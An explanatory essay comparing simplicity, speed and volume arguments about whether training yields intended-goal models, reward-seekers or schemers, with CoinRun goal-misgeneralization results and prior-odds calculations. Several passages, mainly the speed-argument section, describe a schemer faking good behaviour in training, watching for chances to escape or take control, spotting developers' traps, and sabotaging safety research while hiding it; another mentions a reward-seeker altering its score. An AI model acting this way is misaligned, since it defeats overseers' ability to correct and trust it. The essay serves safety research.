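# Simplicity, speed and volume arguments about learned goals: where their predictions differ and whether experiments can separate them

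## Why good training results leave the learned goal open

Simplicity, speed and volume arguments predict which goal a trained neural network will have when several goals would have produced equally good results in training. Simplicity arguments rely on the length of the shortest specification of what the network computes, speed arguments on the number of steps the computation takes, and volume arguments on the share of possible networks that behave in the same way. The arguments matter most in AI safety, where one worry is that a model will behave well in training for reasons that later lead it to behave badly.

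A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network, without writing a goal into them. Training usually starts from random weights. A computer runs the network on examples and calculates the training loss, which measures how far the outputs fall short of what the developers asked for. Gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats, often millions of times. In reinforcement learning, the network chooses actions in an environment, the developers define a reward, and the shifts make well-rewarded actions more likely.

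A trained model can still have a goal. Its learned goal is whatever its behaviour is organised to bring about, including in situations that training did not cover. Those situations matter because several goals may fit the model's behaviour in training equally well.

### The CoinRun agent

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform video game, to test how well agents handle levels they were not trained on. The agent starts at the far left, and its only reward comes from a single coin at the far right, with deadly obstacles in between.

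Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested which goal such an agent would learn in the game. They trained it for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. Since the coin always lay against the right-hand wall, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every level. Then they put the coin in random reachable places. The agent dodged enemies as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one the reward was for.

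An agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident, so its collection rate means little without a comparison. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a follow-up experiment in which a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The gap may only reflect the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see the coin. "Go right" therefore summarises the agent's behaviour well, though perhaps not completely.

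Another goal, "go to the end wall", fits the training levels just as well. To tell the two goals apart, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was present. Two parts of the same system had generalised differently, even though they were trained together on the same levels.

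Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to handle coins placed anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues proposed a test for whether behaviour is goal-directed. It compares how probable an agent's recorded moves are under two mixtures, one of agents that each pursue some reward and one of fixed rules that map observations to actions. The behaviour counts as goal-directed if the moves are more probable under the first. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a walker heading for the target's old position was an agent, and 0.07 for one that wandered at random until it reached a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so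 claims about the goals of large models rest on looser judgement.

### Three models with the same training record

Moving the coin separated two possible goals for the CoinRun agent, "go right" and "get the coin", because they then called for different actions. This method cannot separate some of the possible goals of a more capable model that understands it is in training. Suppose developers reward such a model for collecting gold coins. An intended-goal model pursues gold coins for their own sake. A reward-seeker pursues high reward in training for its own sake, and collects coins because they bring reward. A schemer has some other, longer-term goal, and collects coins because good training results will help it reach that goal later, for instance by sparing it from modification.

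*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a study of how likely the schemer is, compares the three to employees of a firm that makes widgets. One wants to make good widgets, another wants good performance reviews, and a third wants good reviews to get a raise and eventually buy a nicer house. If the reviews are accurate, all three make the same widgets.

More varied training does not help much here. Wherever the developers put the coin, the reward-seeker and the schemer have reason to fetch it, because both act on an understanding of what earns reward. They would behave differently once that reason no longer applied. A reward-seeker with access to the scoring computer might change the score, and a schemer might stop fetching coins once nobody could correct it. Carlsmith thinks developers can test for reward-seekers by giving a model an episode in which bad behaviour openly earns reward and seeing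 whether it behaves badly, though a schemer has a motive not to. He also expects that real models may mix these motives, and that the extra reasoning a schemer has to do could reduce its reward. Models with different goals would therefore not behave exactly alike in training, but they would be similar enough to make it hard to tell which goal a model has learned.

### Prior odds and fit

What decides between candidates that training cannot tell apart is inductive bias: whatever makes a training process more likely to produce one model than another when both fit the data equally well. A prior is an inductive bias written as a probability distribution over models before the training data come in. All three arguments then have the same form, which is Bayes' rule for two candidates A and B and training data D:

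log [P(A | D) / P(B | D)] = log [P(A) / P(B)] + [log P(D | A) − log P(D | B)]

The left-hand side is the log posterior odds, which measure how much more likely training is to end in A than in B. The right-hand side contains the log prior odds and the difference in fit. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and each bit doubles the odds.

In CoinRun, when the coin is always at the right, the two goals fit equally well, so the prior alone determines which is more probable. Suppose, for illustration, that the prior favours "go right" by 20 bits, about a million to one, and that each level with a moved coin counts one bit against it. Twenty such levels would cancel the prior. Two per cent of 100,000 levels is 2,000, so it is not very surprising that such a small share was enough.

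Training results cannot distinguish between candidate goals that produce the same behavior on every training example. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) study classifiers and give a function a likelihood of 1 if it matches every training label and 0 otherwise. The functions that match therefore differ in posterior probability only because their prior probabilities differ. In the paper's experiments, these differences spanned hundreds of orders of magnitude.

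The size of the gap matters as well as its direction. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described developers as some number of bits "underwater" if the prior favours the schemer. A modest intervention might overcome a gap of ten bits, but a gap of ten thousand might require a fundamentally different way of training. He thought it unclear where in that range the true figure lies.

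The three arguments use different priors, so they may rank the three candidates differently. Under the simplicity argument, prior probability falls with every extra bit of description length. Under the speed argument, it falls with every extra step of running time. Under the volume argument, it is given by parameter volume, the share of weight space that a behaviour occupies.

### The assumption of low path dependence

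All three arguments compare finished models and leave out the order in which training built their parts. That is safe only if path dependence is low. Path dependence is the degree to which the final model depends on the route training took, rather than only on the data and the inductive bias. In evolution, the route plausibly matters a great deal. Carlsmith suggests the wheel as an example. Wheels may be rare in animals because natural selection has to reach them by small steps, each of which must be an advantage, though they may also be of little use in most habitats.

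Hubinger's talk gave evidence for both high and low path dependence. For high path dependence, he cited McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019). *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* describes how they further trained the language model BERT, 100 separate times, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier on top. On familiar kinds of sentence, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs with subject and object swapped, where the correct answer is that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Hubinger added that reinforcement learning runs with identical settings sometimes succeed and sometimes learn almost nothing, and that chance differences between runs can be large enough to produce spurious statistical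 significance in published comparisons.

As evidence for low path dependence, Hubinger cited grokking, in which a network trained on arithmetic performs poorly for a long time and then arrives at the exact algorithm, apparently whatever happened earlier. He also cited Mingard and colleagues, who trained between 10,000 and a million small networks per experiment on two-class problems, such as sorting images or film reviews, and counted how often each pattern of answers on test examples came up. They then estimated how often the same pattern would come up if one drew weights at random and kept only the draws that fitted the training data. The two frequencies agreed closely, with smaller differences that depended on the training settings. Hubinger leaned "a little bit towards low path dependence" but said both high and low path dependence were still plausible.

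The BERT result is weaker evidence against the three arguments than it looks, because a training process that draws from a broad posterior will produce different models on different runs even when the prior sets how often each kind appears. Carlsmith notes that the findings of McCoy and colleagues are compatible with those of Mingard and colleagues. He distinguishes between whether reruns differ and whether building a model step by step leads to a different result than jumping directly to the end would. Only a difference of the second kind would undermine reasoning from priors, and he guesses that the path does matter.

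Hubinger and Vivek Hebbar, in the post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, listed eight such properties that might not occur together and mostly took no position on them. A reader replied with a small experiment in which he trained a simple network for about 100 steps with a penalty on the size of its weights, then removed the penalty. The network settled on a different boundary between its two classes than it did without the early penalty, and kept that boundary for at least 5,000 more steps. Another reader answered that a deliberate intervention can produce an outcome that ordinary runs almost never reach, so the result shouldn't change estimates of how ordinary runs turn out.

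Later work suggests that how much a network's early state affects the final solution depends on how it is trained. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that extremely small disturbances early in training reliably lead otherwise identical runs to different solutions, but that this sensitivity fades quickly as training continues. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, varied the scale of the random starting weights in image classifiers. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate (small steps), every setting in one series passed 99.5% accuracy on the training images, but test accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 85.0% depending on the starting scale. Training for 5,000 passes through the data left this spread essentially unchanged. The spread vanished under a well-tuned recipe with larger steps and weight decay,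 a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights.

These are measurements of accuracy, so no one can infer a learned goal from them. But they are some evidence that low path dependence holds under some training recipes and fails under others. That complicates any test of the three arguments, because changing the weight decay may alter both the prior and how appropriate it is to use a prior at all.

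### What a divergent prediction is

The original CoinRun result does not separate the three arguments, because any of them could have been used to predict it. "Go right" is plausibly shorter to specify than "find the coin and go to it", quicker to compute, and the behaviour of a larger share of possible networks. Adding training levels with moved coins does not help either, because "go right" then fits training less well and all three arguments lead to the same expectation.

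A useful test needs a divergent prediction, which means that two arguments imply different shifts in the learned goal after the same change to training. In terms of the formula, the change must leave the candidates' fit equal, and the arguments must disagree about whether the log prior odds move or in which direction. Suppose developers give a network more layers, and so more serial steps, without changing the task. If the prior depends on running time, the extra layers should help a candidate whose reasoning takes longer. If it depends on description length, the odds should not move, provided the shortest specification of each candidate stays the same. To find out which goal the network had learned, the experimenter would still need a situation outside training in which the candidates act differently, such as the one Langosco and colleagues created by moving the coin.

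## The three arguments and the goals they predict

### The simplicity argument

Hubinger set out the simplicity argument in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. He assumes that training is so varied and demanding that a model cannot do well without fully understanding what its developers want. He then treats the model as three parts. The world model holds what the network knows, the optimizer works out how to achieve a goal given that knowledge, and the goal is whatever the optimizer works towards. The description lengths of the parts add up:

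length of model ≈ length of world model + length of optimizer + length of goal

Every candidate must perform the same tasks, so each needs much the same knowledge and planning ability. The world model and the optimizer therefore cancel out of the comparison, leaving only the length of the goal.

An intended-goal model could store its goal in two ways. The network might contain the developers' goal written out in full, so that every detail adds to the length. Or it might contain a pointer, a short instruction to pursue whatever a certain part of the world model represents, such as "what the developers want". A pointer can be much shorter, but it has to pick out the right thing in every situation. Hubinger compares it to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. That rule is short and usually leads the duckling to its mother, but it fails if a human raises the duckling, and a rule that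 never failed would be longer.

A schemer's goal can be as short as "paperclips, for ever", because almost any long-term goal gives a schemer a reason to perform well in training. If the shortest adequate form of the intended goal takes K_I bits and the shortest long-term goal takes K_S bits, the log prior odds in favour of the schemer are K_I − K_S.

Training should favor schemers once the objective is complex enough, because K_I grows with the objective's complexity and K_S doesn't. Simple objectives should be safer. Hubinger guesses that language models trained only to predict text won't become schemers, partly because "predict the world" is such a short goal, and he is more worried about later training on something like human approval. He also thinks reward-seekers are unlikely, because reward is usually complicated to specify in terms of the model's surroundings, where it could be the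 output of a formula or a value in some transistors. Carlsmith is confused about why predicting text should be a significantly simpler goal than getting reward.

The simplicity argument assumes that training favours short descriptions, but a description's length depends on the language it is written in. Any general-purpose programming language can imitate any other with a fixed amount of extra code, which theorists usually ignore. Carlsmith is not sure they can ignore it here, because the differences in length between goals may also be small. He prefers to measure simplicity by the number of parameters (weights) a network uses to encode something. This measure also suggests why training would favour simple goals: they leave more parameters free to help earn reward.

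Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the premise may be circular. In an efficient language, likely things have short names, so "short" may just mean "likely". In that case, we can't use our intuitions about which goals are simple to infer which are probable. They add that the known biases of neural networks count against schemers. For example, networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it sees a subtle sign that it can get away with scheming.

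One can avoid the circularity by measuring simplicity independently, for instance by how far a compression program can shrink a function's outputs. Carlsmith cites experiments in which functions that are simple by such a measure are also more probable under random weights. He points out that a bias towards simple patterns helps a network predict the world because the world's patterns tend to be simple. But a goal doesn't predict anything, so this explanation gives no reason to expect simple goals.

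Carlsmith also doubts that everything except the goal cancels out. A schemer has to reason about why reward is useful and when to stop cooperating, and this may take parameters that other models don't need. Hubinger answers that a schemer can work out what the developers want each time it needs to. The conclusion then exists only in the activations, the temporary values that a network computes while it handles an input, so it uses running time but no weights. This works if the planning ability that every candidate needs is general enough to do the schemer's reasoning as well. Steven Byrnes, in a comment on Belrose and Pope's post, argues that we can assume this for very capable AI, because a system that powerful can already deceive and plan far ahead. That seems right for such systems, but the argument is then much weaker for today's models or for the early stages of training.

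Belrose and Pope reject the division into parts. They argue that an optimizer able to serve any goal would have to carry a lot of knowledge irrelevant to the goal it has, and that training a whole network for a task generally works better than building it from reusable modules. They expect networks to learn many habits that suit particular contexts, which people then summarize as a goal. Even a system with an explicit internal objective may not pursue it in any broad sense. Their example, a hospital planner, generates many plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice suit and picks the one with the lowest risk. With enough plans to choose from, they expect it to find errors in the scoring, such as a good score for a plan in which staff constantly clean the operating room and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery. If they are right, there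 may be no separate goal to measure. Hubinger also doubts that real models will divide neatly into three parts, but he expects conclusions from the simplified picture to carry over.

### How much a shorter goal saves

Even if the three-part model is right, the schemer's saving may be small. Carlsmith first sets a rough upper limit on it. If a trillion-parameter model uses at most 1% of its parameters to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and it has at least 10,000 such concepts, then each concept takes at most about a million parameters, or one millionth of the network.

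The true saving should be far smaller, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to give the developers what they want. The comparison should count only the complexity added by turning a concept already in the world model into a goal, and this may hardly depend on how complex the concept is. Carlsmith's example is *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. It may be a more complex concept than pleasure, but once a model has both, "go for that" is equally short whichever one it points to.

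He then estimates the pointer's length. If the world model contains 2^50 concepts, about a quadrillion, 50-bit labels are enough to tell them all apart, so an efficient labelling scheme needs no more than 50 bits on average. If the intended goal's pointer is of roughly average length and each bit takes one parameter, the schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network.

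Whether 50 bits is small depends on how training converts length into probability. It is a negligible share of the network's capacity, but under a prior in which every extra bit halves the probability, it amounts to odds of about a quadrillion to one. Carlsmith does not assume that training follows such a prior. For someone who does, his bound still suggests that differences between goals won't put developers 10,000 bits "underwater", the bad case in Hubinger's talk, but it does not rule out a gap of ten or twenty bits.

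Carlsmith thinks schemers still have some advantage. Suppose a model stores its concepts in a numbered database, with the intended goal at position 12,634 and reward at 35,364. Written in binary, those positions take 14 and 16 digits. If any of the first 100 entries could serve as a schemer's goal, 7 digits are enough. But concepts that matter a lot in training might get the low numbers, which would shorten the positions of the intended goal and reward too. He concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but that the difference may be very small.

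### The speed argument

The speed argument, by contrast, is that if training favours computations with fewer steps, an intended-goal model should be more likely than a schemer. An intended-goal model can go straight from its goal to the task, while a schemer first has to work out that doing the task well will serve some other goal. Hubinger agrees that schemers are at a disadvantage on speed.

Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of extra reasoning:

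- **Deciding to perform well in training.** The model has to reason back from its long-term goal to the conclusion that good training results will serve it. That involves predictions about whether its goal will survive further training and whether it will ever have a chance to act on it.
- **Watching for opportunities.** The model has to check, often and accurately enough, whether it could now escape or take control, even though developers may stage false opportunities to catch it.
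- **Undermining the developers early.** A schemer may insert security holes into code or sabotage safety research while it is still under human control. It then needs to plan the sabotage and also to hide it. This kind is optional.

People who worry most about schemers tend to reply that all this is easy for a sophisticated model. They argue that it only has to notice that avoiding modification now will bring it more power later, and that it will be able to tell real opportunities from traps and refrain from sabotage when it looks risky.

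Carlsmith finds this plausible for the decision to perform well and less plausible for the rest. He compares a closely monitored schemer to someone planning a coup in a surveillance state, where the police constantly set traps and control much of the available information. Checking too much takes effort away from the task, which lowers reward, and being too cautious gives developers time to improve their safeguards, perhaps with the schemer's own help. Sabotage is harder still, because a spy who sabotages the Manhattan Project has to act differently from a loyal employee, while a spy who only pretends to be loyal does not.

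A model could save time by storing the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it on every input. Carlsmith notes that the stored conclusion might take up parameters, just as a goal does. Storing it would then reduce running time but increase description length. The arrangement could also be unstable, since training might keep the conclusion, which produces the good behaviour, and remove the goal that led to it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) describes a similar possibility, in which a schemer that only ever needs to get reward gradually becomes a reward-seeker because it loses its other tendencies.

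The same post ranks reward-seekers ahead of schemers on speed, because a reward-seeker can skip the reasoning about why reward is useful. It also considers a "kludge" of separate drives that each apply in particular contexts. A kludge might be faster than either, since each drive can respond directly to the current situation, but it would do badly in new situations where no drive fits. A schemer could also rely on fast habits for routine work, so the speed argument is strongest when a task leaves little time to think and the schemer's reasoning is different every time.

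Carlsmith gives two ways in which training might favour speed. Extra reasoning could lower reward by using up computation that the task needs, or training could have a bias towards quick computations that is independent of reward. Belrose and Pope offer some support for the second by describing deep networks as ensembles of shallower ones, in which long chains of if-then reasoning would be hard to implement. Hubinger notes that a network's size traditionally sets a hard limit on running time but does not penalise each step. His main worry is that a preference for speed is uncompetitive. Developers build bigger models because more computation gives better results, so he expects them to move away from any pressure towards speed.

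Carlsmith's best guess is that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal. He roughly estimates that the reasoning uses about 0.1% of the model's computation, while the simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of its parameters. But he warns that either difference could easily be too small to affect the outcome. Training would have to optimise very hard to be sensitive to a 0.1% difference, and when developers stop training could matter more.

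### The volume argument

The volume argument has two premises. The first is that training finds each type of model with a probability proportional to its share of the weight settings that perform well. Experiments by Mingard and colleagues support this for small classifiers. The second is that schemers have a larger share than intended-goal models or reward-seekers. Nobody has measured these shares, so people usually count something easier, and the answer depends on what they count.

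Carlsmith's "strict counting argument" is that, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer, because there are more possible schemers than intended-goal models or reward-seekers. An intended-goal model and a reward-seeker each need one specific goal, while a schemer can value paperclips, staples, happiness or almost anything else, as long as it cares about the long term.

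In his talk, Hubinger makes a similar count using an analogy he credits to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, in which God wants people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he has the same values as God, and there is essentially only one way to have those values. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible says, and there are several ways to point to a Bible. Blaise Pascal follows it because he fears hell, and his other interests could be anything.

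Carlsmith does not accept, as it stands, the inference that a kind of outcome is more likely because there are more ways for it to occur. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but that doesn't make cars hard to build, because builders don't arrange the parts at random. Similarly, Bob's neighbourhood might have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but he may still go to the Mexican one because he prefers the food.

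He also shows how quickly selection can overcome a large numerical advantage. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, and each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals. A hundred extra steps would cancel the imbalance, and a very large training run may have more than a million steps. The figures are made up, and the example only works if something about schemers, such as their extra reasoning, makes them perform worse.

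Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version, the "hazy counting argument". According to this argument, so many different goals lead to scheming that we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a good reason to think training avoids it. He admits that the argument is unprincipled. It mostly reflects uncertainty about what training favours.

**Counting functions.** Belrose and Pope reply with an argument of the same form whose conclusion is plainly false. They take a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that give the right answer on all 992 examples is

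19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561

The share of these functions that get even half of the remaining problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. If training picked among them at random, the network would almost certainly fail on new problems, but it learns to add. Networks can also represent the bad functions, so an inability to represent them doesn't explain this. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained image classifiers to do badly on new examples. These networks were near perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new examples, and their weights were often close to those of networks that generalised well.

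Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when we have no reason to favour one. The result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random within the circle. A count of goals gives no probability until we know how training produces goals, just as no answer about the chord is correct until we know how it is drawn.

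One way to defend the count of goals is to apply indifference only to causes, not to their effects, a restriction that Belrose and Pope take from the philosopher Michael Huemer. If an AI's goal explains its behaviour, we could count goals without counting functions, and the addition example would no longer be a fair comparison. Belrose and Pope answer that the behaviour explains the goal, since a goal is only a convenient summary of behaviour. So the dispute depends on whether a network has a distinct goal inside it, as the three-part model assumes.

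**Counting weight settings.** Hubinger replied to Belrose and Pope that counting functions is never sound, and that the counting arguments he likes have always been about weight settings. Many settings can produce the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Suppose a network's weights hold 1,000 bits. If a general method of addition fixes 300 of them, the other 700 can take any value, which gives 2^700 settings. If memorising the examples fixes 900, there are only 2^100 settings that memorise, however many functions they produce. A count of weight settings can therefore predict that the network will learn to add.

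This reply repairs the form of the argument but doesn't support the premise about schemers. To use that premise, we would have to know how many weight settings produce a schemer, and Hubinger agreed that we don't understand weight space well enough to count them effectively. The figures in his talk can't replace such a count, because there cannot be only one weight setting for the model that resembles Christ. We can swap two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes.

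In the comments on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a reader argued that the exact measure hardly matters, because friendly goals fill a tiny share of almost any reasonable space. The post's author replied that evolution gives animals legs all the time, even though legs would result from only a vanishingly small share of the possible sets of DNA that produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse. The reader agreed that we should study the selection process, but maintained that the count is still some evidence. That seems fair, since the count gives us a reason to look for a selection pressure that would make the rarer outcome likely, though it becomes weaker evidence as we learn more about that pressure.

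### When counting and simplicity disagree

Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are two forms of the same argument. Statements like "the goal is aardvark" and "the goal is abacus" far outnumber "the goal is helpfulness". But "the goal is", with the rest left to chance, is also a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness". Any sensible prior over bit strings should therefore favour a goal left to chance for both reasons.

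The two can still come apart, depending on how we score a type of model that has many members. Hubinger approximates the probability of each type by looking only at its shortest member. The alternative is to add up the probabilities of all its members. Suppose that there are 1,024 possible schemer goals of 20 bits each and one intended goal of 15 bits, and that each bit halves the probability. The shortest schemer goal is 5 bits longer than the intended goal, so by the shortest-member rule the intended goal is favoured by 2^5, or 32 to 1. The total weights are:

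intended goal: 2^−15

schemer goals: 1,024 × 2^−20 = 2^10 × 2^−20 = 2^−10

Schemers are now favoured by 32 to 1, because each schemer goal is 32 times less probable than the intended goal but there are 1,024 of them. With N schemer goals of equal length, the log odds in favour of schemers are log₂ N + K_I − K_S, so in this example the odds would be even with 32 schemer goals.

The rules would agree again if training could leave part of the goal to chance, as Byrnes suggests. Suppose all 1,024 schemer goals begin with the same 10 bits and differ only in the last 10. Specifying "a schemer with some goal or other" then takes just 10 bits, 5 fewer than the intended goal, which gives the same 32 to 1 odds as the total.

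This affects how much Carlsmith's bound on pointers can show. Suppose that all 2^50 concepts have labels of exactly 50 bits, and that one in 1,024 of them would do as a schemer's goal. The shortest schemer goal then has no simplicity advantage over the intended goal, but there are 2^40 schemer goals, so their total weight is about a trillion times that of the intended goal. Adding up the weights in this way turns the simplicity argument into the strict counting argument. Equal pointer lengths don't answer that argument, so we need a different objection, such as Carlsmith's doubt that training picks goals in proportion to these weights.

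The table gives the default predictions for a model that understands its training and whose developers want something complicated, assuming all the candidate goals perform equally well.

| Argument | Default prediction | Place of the reward-seeker | Main point in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity, shortest member | Schemer, by a margin that grows with the complexity of the intended goal | Behind the schemer; unclear against the intended-goal model | Whether a complex goal needs more than a short pointer |
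| Simplicity, total weight | Schemer, by a larger margin if many goals lead to scheming | Behind the schemer, because it needs one specific goal | Whether training picks goals in proportion to their total weight |
| Speed | Intended-goal model | Ahead of the schemer | Whether training is sensitive to a few extra steps |
| Volume | Schemer, if having more possible goals means filling more weight space | Behind the schemer, on the same condition | How many weight settings produce each type |

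## When parameter volume and description length agree

Simplicity and volume arguments both predict schemers by default, possibly for the same reason. If behaviours with short descriptions fill most of weight space, a training process that favours volume also favours simplicity, and the two arguments are the same. The connection is easiest to see in computer programs, where we can count the bits in a description.

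### Padding in programs of fixed length

Imagine a computer that runs programs of exactly 20 bits, and a function whose shortest program needs only 8. The other 12 bits can take any values, as long as the computer never reads them, so at least 2^12 programs compute the function. Someone who picks one of the 2^20 programs at random gets this function with a probability of at least

2^12 / 2^20 = 2^−8

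If a rival function's shortest program has 13 bits, it leaves 7 bits free, so the function's share is 2^−13. If padding accounts for nearly all the programs that compute each function, the first function is 2^5, or 32, times as likely as the rival. Each extra bit of description length halves the share, even though the prior has no built-in preference for short programs.

The earlier example had one intended goal of 15 bits and 1,024 schemer goals of 20 bits each. Among programs of 30 bits, the intended goal can be padded in 2^15 ways. Each schemer goal can be padded in 2^10 ways, which makes 2^20 in total, so the volume argument favours schemers by 32 to 1. It therefore agrees with the version of the simplicity argument that adds up the weights of all schemer goals, and disagrees with the version that counts only the shortest one.

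### From programs to weights

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, uses padding to connect neural networks with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible program and gives short ones more weight. The ideal method is impossible to compute, so Bushnaq limits the programs in length, running time and memory. A learner starts by giving all of them the same probability and updates by Bayes' rule on each example. Its total prediction error, in bits, then obeys

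error of the learner ≤ error of program q + description length of q

for every program q within the limits. The learner does nearly as well as any short program that can run in the time available. Bushnaq doesn't assume that new examples resemble old ones, which matters here because goals often differ only in unfamiliar situations.

The version for networks replaces programs with weight settings. Take a bounded region of weight space, give every point in it the same prior probability, and choose a weight setting w and a tolerance ε. Some share of the region consists of settings that assign almost the same probabilities as w on every possible input, with logarithms that differ by at most ε. Call the negative logarithm of that share C:

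C(w, ε) = log₂ (volume of the region / volume of the settings that match w)

If the matching settings fill 2^−300 of the region, C is 300 bits. After n examples,

error of the learner ≤ error of w + nε + C(w, ε)

The learner's probability for the data is an average over the whole region. That average is at least 2^−C times the average over the fraction 2^−C of the region whose parameters lose at most ε bits per example relative to w. Taking negative logarithms gives the bound, in which C plays the same role as description length does for programs.

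So far this agreement is circular in the way Belrose and Pope described, because C measures length in the network's own code, where "short" just means "likely". The agreement is informative only if lengths in that code match lengths in an ordinary programming language. Bushnaq offers two conjectures about whether they do.

The first conjecture is that a learner using programs can match any network, with a penalty no greater than the number of bits needed to describe the network's architecture. Bushnaq thinks something like this is true, because a computer with enough time and memory can simulate any network as precisely as we like. The second conjecture is that a learner using networks can match any program, with a penalty no greater than the number of bits needed to set up a general-purpose computer inside the network. If both were true, switching from programs to networks would be almost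 like switching between programming languages.

Bushnaq thinks the second conjecture is false for some architectures. The derivation works for any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and a random polynomial probably doesn't behave much like a random program. The conjecture may still hold for architectures that can imitate a general-purpose computer, such as recurrent networks, which feed their results back into themselves, and transformers (the usual architecture of language models) when they write out their reasoning step by step. Bushnaq tried to prove it for such transformers but failed.

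The difficulty was finding a part of a network that can vary as freely as the unused bits that pad a short program. If each bit of a program occupies one neuron, a short program leaves some neurons unused, and these must not disturb the computation. A strongly negative bias (a constant added to a neuron's input) keeps a neuron silent, and its other weights can then take almost any value. But the bias has to stay strongly negative, so each unused neuron reduces the parameter volume somewhat, which an unused bit does not do.

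This could change how much each bit of program length affects the odds without changing which function is favoured. Suppose, for illustration, that storing a bit in a neuron reduces the volume by 3 bits (a factor of 8) and silencing a neuron reduces it by 1 bit (a factor of 2). In a network with 20 such neurons, the 8-bit program reduces the volume by 8 × 3 + 12 × 1 = 36 bits and the 13-bit program reduces it by 13 × 3 + 7 × 1 = 46 bits. The shorter program is still favoured, but by 10 bits instead of 5, so the odds are about 1,000 to 1 instead of 32 to 1.

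The relevant kind of description may also depend on the network's architecture. In *Proof idea*, an earlier sketch of the argument, Bushnaq suggests that volume is related to program length in recurrent networks and to circuit size in networks that pass data through their layers only once. A program can repeat an instruction a million times without getting longer, but a circuit needs new components for each repetition. If Bushnaq is right, volume in a single-pass network may favor short computations, much as the speed argument does.

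The mathematician Daniel Murfet replied to the sketch that volume isn't automatically linked to program length. He pointed out that description length matters in the standard theory because someone has chosen a prior that favours short programs. Padding resolves this objection for programs, because a uniform prior is then enough. For networks, the objection stands until someone proves the second conjecture for the given architecture.

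### Fixed size and fixed running time

Belrose made a more basic objection in the dispute with Hubinger over counting arguments. Training adjusts the weights of one circuit with a fixed structure, size and running time, rather than searching through programs or circuits of varying length. Belrose concluded that priors over programs don't apply to neural networks, whether they favour short programs, fast programs or small circuits. Hubinger answered that one could easily restrict such a prior to algorithms of a fixed size, and Belrose asked for an example.

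In the padding example, all the programs have 20 bits, yet functions with short descriptions still get larger shares because the padding bits can take any value. A fixed size is therefore compatible with a simplicity prior, provided that simple behaviours leave part of the network free. Belrose seems to accept a version of this in later work with Adam Scherlis, which treats the negative logarithm of volume as a description length.

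The objection is stronger against speed priors. In Bushnaq's derivation, the time limit excludes programs that run for too long but doesn't penalise each step. Two 8-bit programs get the same share from padding even if one finishes in ten steps and the other needs ten thousand, as long as both finish in time. So a fixed running time gives no general reason to expect training to favour the faster of two computations that both fit, though in a single-pass network it might still do so if the slower one needs more components.

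### What random networks compute

Researchers can check whether simple functions fill more of weight space by drawing weights at random. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defines the parameter-function map, which maps each setting of the weights to the function the network computes.

One experiment used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons, and one binary output. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, and there are 2^128 functions, about 3 × 10^38. The researchers drew up to 10 billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. The functions' probabilities varied by an estimated 39 orders of magnitude. A sample of 10 billion can show only about ten of these orders directly, and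 the estimate for the rest comes from a simple curve that fitted the sample closely.

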